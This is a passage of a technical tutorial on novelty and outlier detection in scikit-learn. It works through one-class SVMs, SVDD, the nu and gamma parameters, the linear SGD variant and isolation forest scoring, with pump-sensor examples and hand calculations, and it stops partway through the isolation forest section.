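# Novelty and outlier detection in scikit-learn: one-class SVMs, isolation forests and how to set their thresholds

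## What do novelty and outlier detectors do, and how does scikit-learn run them?

Anomaly detection is the task of finding observations that come from a different process than the ordinary ones. Engineers use it to catch machine faults, security teams to spot network intrusions, and banks to find fraud. *Calibration of One-Class SVM for MV set estimation* (2015) describes the abnormal observations as unknown beforehand. A detector therefore learns what ordinary data look like, scores each point by how unusual it is, and flags the points whose scores fall beyond a threshold. "Normal" data here are the ordinary observations that a detector should accept, whatever the shape of their distribution.

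Novelty detection means training a detector on clean, normal data and then using it to judge new points. For example, a water pump might have two sensors that measure vibration and bearing temperature every minute. Engineers record a month of readings while they know the pump works, or about 43,000 pairs of numbers. They train the detector on these pairs and use it to judge whether each later reading comes from the same process.

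Suppose instead that the engineers have a two-year archive that includes days when the pump ran badly, but no one recorded which days. Looking for the bad readings in the archive is outlier detection, and the share of readings that are bad is the contamination. The user guide of scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library for Python, distinguishes novelty detection from outlier detection in the same way. Its page *Novelty and Outlier Detection* also calls the first "semi-supervised" and the second "unsupervised". Thomas (2018), in *Anomaly detection in scikit-learn*, distinguishes both from the case where labelled examples of normal data and of anomalies exist, which is ordinary classification with very uneven classes.

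The difference matters most when anomalies resemble one another. Suppose 2% of the archive comes from one worn bearing, and those readings fall in an area a hundredth the size of the area that normal readings cover. If both groups spread evenly over their areas, the normal readings have a density of 0.98 units and the faulty ones 0.02 × 100 = 2 units. A detector that accepts the densest regions first will therefore accept the faulty readings before the normal ones. This is why scikit-learn's documentation says that outliers in a training set "cannot form a dense cluster" if the available detectors are to find them. A detector trained on the clean month flags all the faulty readings, however tightly they cluster, because its training data contain no readings in that area.

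### The region that a detector tries to find

Write f(x) for the probability density of normal data, that is, how thickly normal readings lie around the point x. The obvious rule accepts a point where this density reaches some level τ:

accept x if f(x) ≥ τ

The set of accepted points is a density level set. One can also start from the false alarms. Choose a small share α of normal readings that may fall outside, and look for the smallest region A that holds the rest:

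minimise volume(A) subject to P(A) ≥ 1 − α

Here P(A) is the probability that a normal reading lands in A, and "volume" means length for one sensor and area for two. The solution is a minimum-volume set. *Learning Minimum Volume Sets and Anomaly Detectors from KNN Graphs* (2016) sets up the problem this way, with α as the prescribed false alarm level.

Both rules lead to the same region. If a region holds 95% of normal readings but leaves out a patch where f is high and includes an equally large patch where f is low, swapping the patches raises the probability without changing the volume. The new region can then be trimmed back to 95%, so the original was not the smallest. In the smallest region, f is therefore at least as high at every point inside as at any point outside. For a standard Gaussian distribution and α = 0.05, the smallest region is the interval from −1.96 to 1.96, with length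 3.92 and a density of about 0.058 at both ends. The interval from −1.75 to 2.33 also holds 95%, but its length is 4.08.

Density level sets are always minimum-volume sets, but the converse needs conditions on the density, as *Calibration of One-Class SVM for MV set estimation* notes. The converse can fail where the density is flat. If normal readings are spread evenly between 0 and 1, every interval of length 0.95 inside that range is a minimum-volume set for α = 0.05, and no density level τ singles one out. *Optimal rates for plug-in estimators of density level sets* notes more generally that the region where the density is above a level and the region where it is at or above that level can then differ by an arbitrarily large set.

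When nobody knows what the anomalies look like, we can suppose that they are equally likely anywhere in the range of the sensors. The share of anomalies that a detector misses is then the volume of its accepted region divided by the volume of the whole range, so the smallest region misses the fewest. According to *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020), many classic detectors, including the one-class SVM, make this assumption implicitly. Real faults need not follow it, and a fault whose readings fall in the middle of the normal ones will pass at any sensible threshold.

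In practice f is unknown and there is only a sample. One could estimate the whole density and cut it at τ. According to *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020), this generally needs the most data, because it amounts to estimating the level sets for every α when the user needs only one. It also gives a score that ranks points by how abnormal they are. The direct approach looks for the smallest set that holds the chosen share of the sample points. It cannot search all possible sets, because the smallest set containing 95% of the sample points is just those points, which has zero volume and would reject every new reading. *Mass Volume Curves and Anomaly Ranking* (2017) therefore restricts the search to a chosen collection of sets that includes the level sets or reasonable approximations of them.

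So every detector has to assume something about the shape of the region, and this is where the detectors in scikit-learn differ.

### The scikit-learn interface

The library has five detectors:

- `OneClassSVM` draws a boundary around the training data using a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two points; its parameter nu caps the share of training points left outside.
- `SGDOneClassSVM` fits a linear version of the same model, in time proportional to the number of training points.
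- `IsolationForest` splits the data at random and scores a point by its path length, the number of splits needed to separate it from the rest.
- `LocalOutlierFactor` compares the density around a point with the density around its nearest neighbours.
- `EllipticEnvelope` assumes that normal data are Gaussian and fits an ellipse to their central part.

`LocalOutlierFactor` fits the level-set description least well because it compares each point's density with that of its neighbours. It can therefore flag a point on the fringe of a tight cluster and accept one in a loose cluster where the density is lower.

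All five share a set of methods. `fit(X)` trains the detector on a table X with one row per observation. `score_samples(X)` returns a raw score for each row, and a lower score means a more abnormal point. Training also sets the attribute `offset_`, which is the threshold; how scikit-learn computes it depends on the detector and its settings. The remaining two methods follow from these:

decision_function(x) = score_samples(x) − offset_

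A negative result marks an anomaly. `predict` reduces it to a label, −1 for an anomaly and 1 for a normal point.

The example on scikit-learn's *OneClassSVM* reference page trains on five numbers, 0, 0.44, 0.45, 0.46 and 1, whose scores are 1.7798, 2.0547, 2.0556, 2.0561 and 1.7332. `predict` labels 0 and 1 as anomalies and the three middle numbers as normal, so `offset_` must lie between 1.7798 and 2.0547. Nothing in the data marks 0 and 1 as faulty, but the default nu of 0.5 allows the detector to label up to half of its training points as anomalies.

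Raw scores from different scikit-learn detectors are not comparable. `OneClassSVM` gives positive numbers in that example, `IsolationForest` by default puts the threshold at −0.5 on a scale from 0 down to −1, and `EllipticEnvelope` returns the negative of a distance from the centre of the data. Only the sign of `decision_function` means the same thing for all of them. This consistency is fairly recent. Release 0.20 introduced `score_samples` and `offset_` across the detectors, and code written for earlier releases may treat the threshold differently. PyOD, another Python toolkit for anomaly detection, uses the opposite convention, in which a higher score means a more abnormal point.

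`SGDOneClassSVM` is a linear model, so in two dimensions its boundary is a straight line, which closes the normal region on one side only. In the example on the page scikit-learn's *SGDOneClassSVM*, the training data are four points between (−2, −1) and (2, 1), and the fitted detector labels the point (4, 4) as normal, although it lies far outside them. The detector is therefore meant to be used after a kernel approximation, a preprocessing step that lets the boundary bend in the original space. Results may also change with an upgrade, because the release notes in scikit-learn's *Version 1.9* (2026) list a correction to how this detector uses nu, which can alter `offset_` and the predictions.

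### Why LocalOutlierFactor has a separate mode for new data

By default, `LocalOutlierFactor` does only outlier detection. Its only public labelling method, `fit_predict`, labels the training points, and the attribute `negative_outlier_factor_` holds their scores. To score new readings, the user has to create the detector with `novelty=True`, which enables `predict`, `decision_function` and `score_samples` and removes `fit_predict`.

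The reason is that the detector must leave a training point out of its own neighbourhood when scoring it, but searches the whole training set when scoring a new point. Thomas explains that it is hard for the code to check whether a point was in the training set, so the library leaves the distinction to the user. With `novelty=True` it treats every point as new, so a training point passed to `predict` is counted as its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero.

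The size of the error can be calculated from the example on scikit-learn's *LocalOutlierFactor* page. The training data are −1.1, 0.2, 101.1 and 0.3, with two neighbours per point. The outlier factor of 101.1 is the average of two ratios, each comparing the density around a neighbour with the density around 101.1 itself. Its neighbours 0.3 and 0.2 are about 74.7 and 72.0 times as dense, so the factor is 73.37 and the score is −73.37. If 101.1 is passed to `score_samples` in novelty mode, it counts as one of its own two neighbours, with a ratio of 1. The factor is then the average of 1 and 74.7, which is 37.85, about half the correct value. With a single neighbour, the error would hide the outlier completely, because the factor would be exactly 1, the value for an ordinary point.

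In either mode `negative_outlier_factor_` holds the correct scores for the training data, and anyone who needs those should read them there.

### Measuring a detector

Suppose a detector with `offset_` = −0.5 scores ten new readings from the pump, and an inspection later shows which ones came from a fault.

| Reading | Truth | score_samples | decision_function | predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | anomaly | −0.71 | −0.21 | −1 |
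| B | normal | −0.58 | −0.08 | −1 |
| C | anomaly | −0.55 | −0.05 | −1 |
| D | normal | −0.48 | 0.02 | 1 |
| E | anomaly | −0.47 | 0.03 | 1 |
| F | normal | −0.45 | 0.05 | 1 |
| G | normal | −0.43 | 0.07 | 1 |
| H | normal | −0.42 | 0.08 | 1 |
| I | normal | −0.40 | 0.10 | 1 |
| J | normal | −0.39 | 0.11 | 1 |

The false alarm rate is the share of normal points that the detector flags. It flags only B of the seven normal readings, so the rate is 1/7, or 14%. The detection rate is the share of anomalies that it flags. It flags two of the three, A and C, so the rate is 67%. Both rates depend on the threshold. Raising the threshold to −0.46 would also catch E and increase the detection rate to 100%, but it would flag D too and double the false alarm rate to 29%. Engineers who have only the healthy month can estimate the false alarm rate, but they need known anomalies for every other measure.

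AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how good the ranking is without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly gets a more abnormal score than a randomly chosen normal point, and 0.5 corresponds to chance. The table contains 3 × 7 = 21 pairs of one anomaly and one normal reading. A scores lower than all seven normal readings, C lower than six and E lower than five. That puts 18 pairs in the right order, so the AUROC is 18/21 ≈ 0.86.

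The sign convention can cause errors in the calculation. Scikit-learn's evaluation example labels outliers 1 and normal points 0, but its scores are higher for normal points. Passing these labels and scores unchanged to a routine that expects high scores for class 1 would give 0.14 for this table.

Average precision measures how many of the flagged points are anomalies. When the readings in the table are ranked from the most abnormal score down, the share of anomalies among the readings so far is 1/1 at A, 2/3 at C and 3/5 at E. Average precision is the mean of these three shares, 0.76.

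Unlike AUROC, average precision depends on how rare anomalies are. If the table held ten copies of each normal reading, there would be three anomalies among 70 normal readings. Each anomaly would still rank above the same fraction of normal readings, so AUROC would stay at 0.86. But ten copies of B would now come before C, and ten copies each of B and D would come before E. The shares would become 1/1, 2/12 and 3/23, and average precision would drop to 0.43. For a pump that rarely fails, 0.43 is closer to what the engineer who answers the alarms will see.

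## How does a one-class SVM draw its boundary?

The one-class support vector machine (SVM) finds a region for normal data without first estimating their density. In *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution* (1999 technical report, 2001 journal article), Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues looked for a simple region that a new point from the same source would fall outside with probability at most ν. The user sets ν, called `nu` in scikit-learn, between 0 and 1 in advance. The method uses a kernel to map the data into another space and separates them there from the origin with a flat boundary, which is curved in the original space.

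### Separating the data from the origin

The usual kernel is the Gaussian one:

k(x, y) = exp(−gamma × ‖x − y‖²)

The RBF kernel equals 1 when x and y are the same point and falls towards 0 as they move apart. With gamma = 1, two readings have a similarity of 0.37 at distance 1 and 0.0001 at distance 3.

Every valid kernel can be written as k(x, y) = ⟨Φ(x), Φ(y)⟩, where Φ maps points into another space and ⟨Φ(x), Φ(y)⟩ is the inner product there, the sum of the products of the two points' coordinates. For the Gaussian kernel, that space has infinitely many dimensions, but the one-class SVM doesn't need the coordinates because it uses only inner products, which the kernel computes directly.

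Since k(x, x) = 1, every mapped point lies on a sphere of radius 1 around the origin. All kernel values are positive, so any two mapped points are less than 90 degrees apart, and a plane can always separate a finite set of them from the origin. The origin has an inner product of 0 with every point, and k approaches 0 for readings far apart, so the origin represents a reading that resembles nothing in the training data.

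A plane in the new space consists of the points z with ⟨w, z⟩ = ρ, and its distance from the origin is ρ/‖w‖. The method looks for the plane that lies as far from the origin as possible with the n training points beyond it. Some points may fall short of the plane, each by an amount ξᵢ called its slack, at a price:

minimise ½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/(νn)) Σ ξᵢ

subject to ⟨w, Φ(xᵢ)⟩ ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every i

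To see that this maximises the distance, we can ignore the slack and write d for ρ/‖w‖. The objective becomes ½‖w‖² − d‖w‖. For a given d, this is smallest at ‖w‖ = d, where it equals −d²/2, so a larger distance gives a lower objective.

This is the primal problem, and it involves w, which may have infinitely many coordinates. The dual problem replaces w by one weight per training point. Attach a multiplier aᵢ ≥ 0 to each of the plane constraints and a multiplier bᵢ ≥ 0 to each constraint ξᵢ ≥ 0, and subtract the constraints from the objective:

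L = ½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/(νn)) Σ ξᵢ − Σ aᵢ(⟨w, Φ(xᵢ)⟩ − ρ + ξᵢ) − Σ bᵢξᵢ

At the optimum the derivatives of L are zero. The derivative for w gives w = Σ aᵢΦ(xᵢ), the one for ρ gives Σ aᵢ = 1, and the one for ξᵢ gives aᵢ = 1/(νn) − bᵢ, so no weight can exceed 1/(νn). Putting these back into L leaves the dual:

minimise ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢaⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

subject to 0 ≤ aᵢ ≤ 1/(νn) and Σ aᵢ = 1

The score of any point x is then its weighted similarity to the training data, and the detector accepts x if this score reaches ρ:

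s(x) = Σ aᵢ k(xᵢ, x) ≥ ρ

The conditions for an optimum also tie each training point's weight to its position:

- A point with weight 0 lies inside the boundary or on it, and it has no influence on any score.
- A point with a weight strictly between 0 and 1/(νn) lies exactly on the boundary, so its score equals ρ. This is how the solver finds ρ.
- A point outside the boundary always has the maximum weight, 1/(νn).

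The support vectors are the training points with positive weight. Only they contribute to the sum for s(x), so the fitted detector doesn't need the rest of the training data.

### Three points on a line

For the readings 0, 1 and 4, with gamma = 1 and ν = 0.5, the similarity of 0 and 1 is 0.368, and 4 has almost no similarity to either. No reading's weight can exceed 1/(0.5 × 3) = 0.667.

Suppose that none of the weights reaches its upper or lower limit. All three points then lie on the boundary and have the same score ρ. Ignoring the tiny similarities to 4, this means:

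a₀ + 0.368 a₁ = ρ

0.368 a₀ + a₁ = ρ

a₄ = ρ

The first two lines give a₀ = a₁ = ρ/1.368 = 0.731ρ. The weights add up to 1, so 2.462ρ = 1 and ρ = 0.406. The weights are therefore 0.297, 0.297 and 0.406, all within their limits, which confirms the assumption.

The isolated reading has the largest weight of the three because it has no neighbours to add to its score, so only its own weight can raise the score to ρ. The dual objective also favours this solution, because weight on two similar points adds a cross term aᵢaⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) to the sum, while weight on an isolated point adds almost none.

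A kernel density estimate with the same kernel would give each reading a weight of 1/3. The readings 0 and 1 would each score 0.456 and the reading 4 would score 0.333, so 4 would rank as the most abnormal. The one-class SVM gives all three the same score. With ν = 0.5, the optimisation could leave one reading outside the boundary, but it leaves none.

The reading at 4 falls outside the boundary when the cap on the weights, 1/(3ν), is below the 0.406 it would need to stay on the boundary, which means ν > 0.82. At ν = 0.9, the reading at 4 has a weight and score equal to the cap, 0.370. The readings at 0 and 1 each have a weight of 0.315 and a score of 0.431, which is now the threshold.

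With more data the cap is much lower and a lone outlier is easier to exclude. Suppose 99 readings nearly coincide and one lies far away. The outlier would need half of the total weight to score the same as the other readings, and the cap 1/(100ν) prevents this once ν exceeds 0.02. With five outliers, all far from the other readings and from each other, each would need a sixth of the weight, so ν has to exceed 0.06 to exclude them. In this idealised case ν must be slightly larger than the contamination. With ν = 0.01, at most one of the 100 points can fall outside the boundary, so at least four of the five outliers stay inside or on it.

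This explains the warning in scikit-learn's user guide that `OneClassSVM` is sensitive to outliers and needs a finely tuned `nu` when the training data contain them. Amer, Goldstein and Abdennadher, in *Enhancing One-class Support Vector Machines for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, changed the optimisation so that outliers contribute less to the boundary than normal points do. The problem is smaller on clean data, although one odd but genuine reading can still have a large share of the weight.

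### Scores in scikit-learn's scale

Scikit-learn uses LIBSVM, which Chang and Lin document in *LIBSVM*. LIBSVM scales the weights differently from the 1999 report, multiplying them by νn so that each lies between 0 and 1 and they sum to νn. This also multiplies the scores and the threshold by νn but leaves the boundary unchanged. For the three readings, νn is 1.5, the weights become 0.445, 0.445 and 0.609, and `offset_` is 0.609.

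The five-number example on scikit-learn's reference page (0, 0.44, 0.45, 0.46 and 1) shows this scale. It has scores near 2, which would be impossible if the weights added up to 1, because no similarity exceeds 1. Here gamma is 1 and the weights add up to νn = 2.5. The readings 0 and 1 lie outside the boundary and have the maximum weight of 1 each, 0.44 has the remaining 0.5, and the other two readings have no weight. The score of 0.44 is exp(−0.44²) + exp(−0.56²) + 0.5 = 0.824 + 0.731 + 0.5 = 2.055, which matches the printed value. Since 0.44 lies on the boundary, this is also `offset_`.

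Raw scores therefore depend on the size of the training set and on `nu`. If the three-point detector is refitted with `nu=0.8`, its boundary does not move, but every score is multiplied by 1.6. Anyone who compares raw scores between two fits should first divide each fit's scores by its own νn.

For points on the boundary, `decision_function` is zero only to within the solver's tolerance (`tol`, 0.001 by default), so `predict` may label any of the three readings −1.

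### The smallest enclosing ball

Another way to describe normal data is to draw the smallest ball around them. Tax and Duin did this in 2004 and called the method support vector data description (SVDD). As Chang, Lee and Lin, in *A Revisit to Support Vector Data Description*, set it out, the problem is to find a centre c and a radius R in the kernel's space:

minimise R² + C Σ ξᵢ

subject to ‖Φ(xᵢ) − c‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every i

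Its dual also has one weight per training point:

maximise Σ aᵢ k(xᵢ, xᵢ) − Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢaⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

subject to 0 ≤ aᵢ ≤ C and Σ aᵢ = 1

If the kernel depends only on x − y, as the Gaussian kernel does, k(xᵢ, xᵢ) is the same number for every point. Since the weights add up to 1, the first sum is then a constant. The rest is the dual of the one-class SVM when C = 1/(νn), so both methods find the same weights.

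They also accept the same points. The centre of the ball is c = Σ aᵢΦ(xᵢ), which is the vector w from before, and the squared distance from the centre to a mapped point is

‖Φ(x) − c‖² = k(x, x) − 2s(x) + ‖c‖²

Only s(x) varies with x, so points closer to the centre have higher scores. In the three-point example, ‖c‖² is 0.406 and each reading lies at a squared distance of 1 − 0.812 + 0.406 = 0.594 from the centre, so the radius is 0.77. The mapped data lie on a sphere, and the plane and the ball cut the same cap from it.

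The two methods give different boundaries with other kernels. With a linear kernel, for example, SVDD draws an ordinary ball around the data, while the one-class SVM draws a flat boundary and accepts everything on one side of it.

Chang and colleagues also showed that every C above 1 gives the same solution, a ball that contains all the training points. This range corresponds to ν < 1/n in the one-class SVM, so with 1,000 readings, lowering `nu` from 0.0009 to 0.0001 changes nothing. They found that if C is 1/n or less, the centre is the plain average of the mapped points and a ball of radius zero is optimal, so the detector rejects any point that does not coincide with the centre. C = 1/n corresponds to ν = 1, the largest value `nu` can take.

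Chang and colleagues also repair the original derivation. Tax and Duin's problem is not convex in R, so a solver could in principle stop at a local optimum, and their step to the dual fails if R is zero. Treating R² as the variable makes the problem convex, and Chang and colleagues proved that the usual dual is then correct for every C above 1/n. The centre is always unique, but if every weight is either 0 or C, a whole interval of radii is optimal, and LIBSVM takes the midpoint.

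### What nu guarantees

The limits on the weights imply two facts about the training data. Every point outside the boundary has a weight of exactly 1/(νn), and the weights add up to 1, so there can be at most νn such points. And since no weight exceeds 1/(νn), at least νn points must have a positive weight. So:

share of training points outside ≤ ν ≤ share of support vectors

The shares are 0 and 1 in the three-point example, on either side of ν = 0.5, and 0.4 and 0.6 in the five-number example. They differ by the fraction of points that lie exactly on the boundary. For a finite training set, only the two inequalities are guaranteed. As the training set grows, the difference shrinks to zero and both shares approach ν, provided that the data come independently from a distribution without repeated values and the kernel is smooth enough, as the Gaussian kernel is.

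The scikit-learn user guide describes `nu` differently, as the probability that a new but regular observation falls outside the frontier. Platt and colleagues set out to control this probability, but the algorithm does not guarantee that it equals `nu` for a finite sample. The inequalities apply to the training points, which a boundary usually fits better than new ones.

A leave-one-out argument limits the expected false alarm rate on new points. Removing a training point with weight 0 doesn't change the solution (if the cap on the weights stays the same), so a detector trained without that point would still accept it. Only support vectors can be rejected when they are left out. If new points come from the same distribution as the training data, the expected false alarm rate is therefore at most the expected share of support vectors. The share in a fitted `OneClassSVM` is the length of `support_`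 divided by n. If it is far above `nu`, the false alarm rate may be too.

Platt and colleagues tested the method on 16-by-16-pixel images of handwritten digits from US mail. They trained a detector with a Gaussian kernel on zeros only, then ran it on new zeros and the other nine digits.

| nu | Training zeros outside | Support vectors | New zeros accepted | Other digits accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
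| 5% | 4% | 6% | 91% | 7% |
| 50% | 49% | 50% | 44% | 0% |

Both rows satisfy the inequalities. With `nu` at 5%, the detector flagged 93% of the other digits, although its training data contained none of them. With `nu` at 50%, it flagged all of them but also rejected more than half of the genuine zeros.

The false alarm rates on new zeros were 9% and 56%, both above `nu`. The test set contains 359 zeros, so a true rate of 5% would have produced about 18 false alarms, and the detector raised about 32. Both rates are also higher than the share of support vectors, which should not happen on average if training and test digits come from the same distribution, so the test digits probably differ somewhat from the training digits. New readings from a pump may well differ from the healthy month too, so it is safer to measure the false alarm rate on separate normal data than to assume it equals `nu`.

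### How gamma changes the region

`nu` limits how many training points lie outside, but the shape of the region depends mostly on `gamma`. The three readings 0, 1 and 4 show the whole range of shapes. In the table below, `nu` stays at 0.5, and the weights and thresholds use the scale of the 1999 report.

| gamma | Weights of 0, 1 and 4 | Threshold ρ | Readings accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50, 0, 0.50 | 0.601 | 0 to 4 |
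| 0.3 | 0.32, 0.21, 0.47 | 0.483 | 0 to 1, and 3.7 to 4 |
| 1 | 0.30, 0.30, 0.41 | 0.406 | 0 to 1, and 4 itself |
| 10 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.333 | 0, 1 and 4 themselves |

At gamma = 0.1 the kernel is so wide that the region is a single interval, which includes the gap between 1 and 4 where there are no data. The outlier at 4 does the most harm at this gamma, because a new reading of 2.5 is classified as normal. It is also hard to exclude, because `nu` must exceed 0.67, which also excludes the reading 0 and leaves only the neighbourhood of 1. For very small gamma, the kernel is close to 1 − gamma × ‖x − y‖², and the region approaches the smallest ball around the data in the original space.

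As gamma grows, the interval breaks into smaller ones. The one around 4 separates first and shrinks to almost a single point. The interval from 0 to 1 splits in the middle when gamma passes about 2.4. At gamma = 10 each interval is less than a thousandth wide, so the detector has overfitted its training data and rejects almost every new reading.

None of the four detectors leaves a training point outside its boundary. But with `nu` at 0.5 for all of them, their false alarm rates on new data would range from very low to nearly 100%. The share of training points that are support vectors gives some warning, since it rises from two out of three to all three.

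Far from the training data, the Gaussian kernel's similarities all approach 0, and so does the score. Because the threshold is positive, the detector flags these points whatever gamma is. But the scores don't usefully rank these points by how extreme they are. With gamma = 1, a reading at distance 30 from all the training data has a similarity of exp(−900), which a computer rounds to exactly 0. A reading at distance 300 gets the same score, so `decision_function` returns −`offset_` for both.

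According to scikit-learn's user guide, there is no exact formula for choosing the kernel's width. A later section compares methods for choosing it without example anomalies. The default, `gamma='scale'`, sets gamma to `1 / (n_features * X.var())`. For the three readings this gives 0.35, close to the value in the second row of the table.

`X.var()` is the variance of all the numbers in the table pooled together, which can produce a poor boundary on raw sensor data. Suppose the pump's vibration averages 2 mm/s with a standard deviation of 0.3, and its bearing temperature averages 60 °C with a standard deviation of 3. The pooled variance is about 845, mostly because the two averages are far apart rather than because either sensor's readings vary much. Gamma becomes 0.0006, and the region is close to a circle in raw units. The circle needs a radius of about 6 to hold 95% of the temperatures,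 so the detector would accept a vibration of 6 mm/s, three times the healthy level and 13 standard deviations above the average. If the user first standardises each column to mean 0 and variance 1, gamma is 0.5 and both sensors count equally.

### Training cost and the linear version

The dual problem involves the similarity of every pair of training points. For the month of pump readings, that is 43,000² or about 1.85 billion kernel values, which would take 7.4 GB in single precision. LIBSVM caches only some of them (200 MB by default, less than 3% of the total here) and recomputes the others as needed.

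The solver changes two weights at a time to keep the sum of all the weights fixed. To confirm that it has reached the optimum, it needs the scores of all n points, and each score is a sum over at least νn support vectors. This check alone takes at least νn² kernel values, so training time grows at least with the square of the number of rows.

Scoring is also slow, because the model compares each new reading with every support vector. The pump detector has at least 2,150 support vectors with `nu=0.05` and at least 21,500 with the default `nu=0.5`.

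`SGDOneClassSVM` avoids the pairs by solving the primal problem for w directly. The guide to stochastic gradient descent in scikit-learn derives its objective in a few steps. The best slack for a point is max(0, ρ − ⟨w, xᵢ⟩), so the slack variables can go:

½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/(νn)) Σ max(0, ρ − ⟨w, xᵢ⟩)

Multiplying by ν and writing b for 1 − ρ turns this, apart from a constant, into

(ν/2)‖w‖² + νb + (1/n) Σ max(0, 1 − (⟨w, xᵢ⟩ + b))

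This is the objective of an ordinary linear SVM in which every point has the label 1, with an extra term νb. Stochastic gradient descent minimises it by taking one training point at a time and moving w and b a small step in the direction that lowers the objective for that point. One pass over the data takes time proportional to n. According to the guide, the method typically converges after about a million points, which would be 24 passes over the pump data.

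`SGDOneClassSVM` needs a kernel approximation to draw a curved boundary, usually `Nystroem`, which picks random training points (100 by default) as landmarks and computes the similarity of each reading to each landmark. It turns those 100 similarities into 100 new features whose inner products approximate the kernel. The pump data then require 4.3 million similarities instead of up to 1.85 billion, and a new reading requires 100 comparisons instead of thousands.

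The approximation is poor for readings that are unlike any of the landmarks. Suppose the pump spends 1% of its time in a separate operating mode whose readings resemble no others. The chance that none of 100 random landmarks falls in that mode is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. In that case, all the new features are close to zero for those readings, and with `nu=0.05` the detector will flag them as anomalies. A larger `n_components` reduces this risk.

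Scikit-learn's gallery example *One-Class SVM versus One-Class SVM using Stochastic Gradient Descent* compares the two detectors on 1,000 points in two round clusters, with `nu=0.05` and gamma = 2. It tests both on 40 new normal points and 20 points scattered at random over the whole area, and describes the results as similar. The whole script, including both fits and the plots, takes 0.326 seconds, and the page gives no separate time for either detector. The example isn't meant to compare speed, and 1,000 points would be too few to show much of a difference. The highlights of scikit-learn's release 1.0 recommend the linear version, trained by stochastic gradient descent, for more than 10,000 training points, where it "can be several orders of magnitude faster", but they give no measurements.

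Until scikit-learn 1.9 (June 2026), `SGDOneClassSVM` set the strength of its penalty on ‖w‖² to ν/2 instead of the ν derived above. The error probably had little effect on the boundary. When w and ρ double, ‖w‖² quadruples and every other term in the objective doubles. Halving the penalty strength therefore doubles w and ρ in the exact solution, which leaves the accepted region unchanged. In practice, the labels of some points near the boundary can still change, because gradient descent stops before the exact optimum and its step size depends on the penalty strength.

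Scores from `SGDOneClassSVM` should fall to about half their previous values after the upgrade. `predict` is largely unaffected because `offset_` falls with them. A threshold set by hand on `score_samples` will be about twice as high as it should be and will flag many more normal points, so it needs to be set again. The scores also follow the scale of the 1999 report, not LIBSVM's. In the gallery example, where νn is 50, scores from `OneClassSVM` are about 50 times larger than those from the corrected `SGDOneClassSVM`.

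The linear version can also learn from data that arrive in batches, through its `partial_fit` method. By default, the step size shrinks with each new reading, so later batches move the boundary less and less. This suits a pump whose normal behaviour stays the same, but not one that slowly wears in. *An Efficient Variant of One-Class SVM with Lifelong Online Learning Guarantees* (Suk and Kpotufe, 2025) addresses the second case with SONAR, a one-class SVM that also learns by stochastic gradient descent, in one pass over a data stream whose distribution changes.

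## How does an isolation forest score a point?

Liu, Ting and Zhou introduced the isolation forest in 2008 and described it at greater length in 2012. It splits the data at random places until each point is isolated, and it counts the splits on the path to each point. A point far from the rest usually takes fewer splits to isolate than one in a dense region, so a short path marks an abnormal point. Unlike a one-class SVM, which scores a reading by its similarity to the training data, the forest computes no similarities or distances.

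### Growing the trees

By default, scikit-learn's `IsolationForest` grows 100 trees. For the month of pump readings, with two sensors and about 43,000 rows, each tree grows like this:

1. Draw 256 readings at random, without replacement.
2. Pick one of the two sensors at random, then a value at random between that sensor's lowest and highest readings in the current group.
3. Put the readings up to that value in one group and the others in a second group.
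4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 in every group until it holds a single reading or lies eight splits below the start.

The limit of eight is log₂(256), the number of successive splits needed to isolate each of 256 readings if every split halved its group. For other subsample sizes the library rounds the logarithm up. Deeper trees would mostly separate ordinary readings from one another, and only short paths matter for finding anomalies. If a group at the limit still holds m readings, the algorithm adds c(m), an estimate of the splits it skipped, to the path length. The detector scores a reading, old or new, by passing it down all 100 trees and averaging the path lengths.

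The method therefore needs little computation. Growing the forest takes at most about 205,000 steps, because each of the 100 trees moves 256 readings through at most eight splits, however many rows the table has. Scoring a reading takes at most 800 comparisons of two numbers, whereas the one-class SVM for the pump needs at least 2,150 kernel values with `nu=0.05`. Training takes longer if the user sets `contamination` to a number, because `fit` then scores the whole training set to find the threshold, which adds as many as 34 million comparisons here.

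The small subsamples also mean that about 55% of the pump readings never enter any tree.

Liu's doctoral thesis, *Anomaly detection using isolation* (2011), reports that the method is faster and more accurate than detectors based on distances or densities, and that it finds clustered anomalies as well as isolated ones. A later section of this report compares the detectors on current benchmarks.

### From path length to score

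A path of six splits is short among 256 readings and impossible among four, so the score needs a yardstick that depends on n, the size of the subsample. Suppose that a split of n points is equally likely to leave 1, 2, … or n − 1 of them on the left. Write T(n) for the expected sum of the n path lengths. The first split adds 1 to every path, and then each of the two groups grows a tree of its own:

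T(n) = n + (2/(n − 1)) × (T(1) + T(2) + … + T(n − 1)), with T(1) = 0

This gives T(2) = 2, T(3) = 5 and T(4) = 8.67. The average path length c(n) = T(n)/n has the closed form 2H(n − 1) − 2(n − 1)/n, where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k. It is also the average length of an unsuccessful search in a binary search tree, a standard data structure, and the original papers took it from there. Scikit-learn approximates H(n − 1) with a logarithm:

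c(n) = 2(ln(n − 1) + 0.5772) − 2(n − 1)/n for n > 2, with c(2) = 1 and c(1) = 0

For n = 256 this is 10.24. The score in the original papers compares a point's average path length E[h(x)] with this yardstick:

s(x) = 2^(−E[h(x)]/c(n))

A point with an average path length of c(n) scores 0.5, and shorter paths push the score towards 1. With 256 readings per tree, the score cannot exceed 0.93, which a point gets when the first split isolates it in every tree.

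Scikit-learn reverses the sign, so `score_samples` returns −s(x). A later section discusses the meaning of the default threshold of −0.5.

### Four readings worked by hand

The example in scikit-learn's `IsolationForest` documentation fits the model to −1.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 100. With only four rows, every tree uses all of them. The values span 101.1 units, of which 99.5 lie between 0.5 and 100, so the first split has a 98.4% chance of isolating 100 in each tree.

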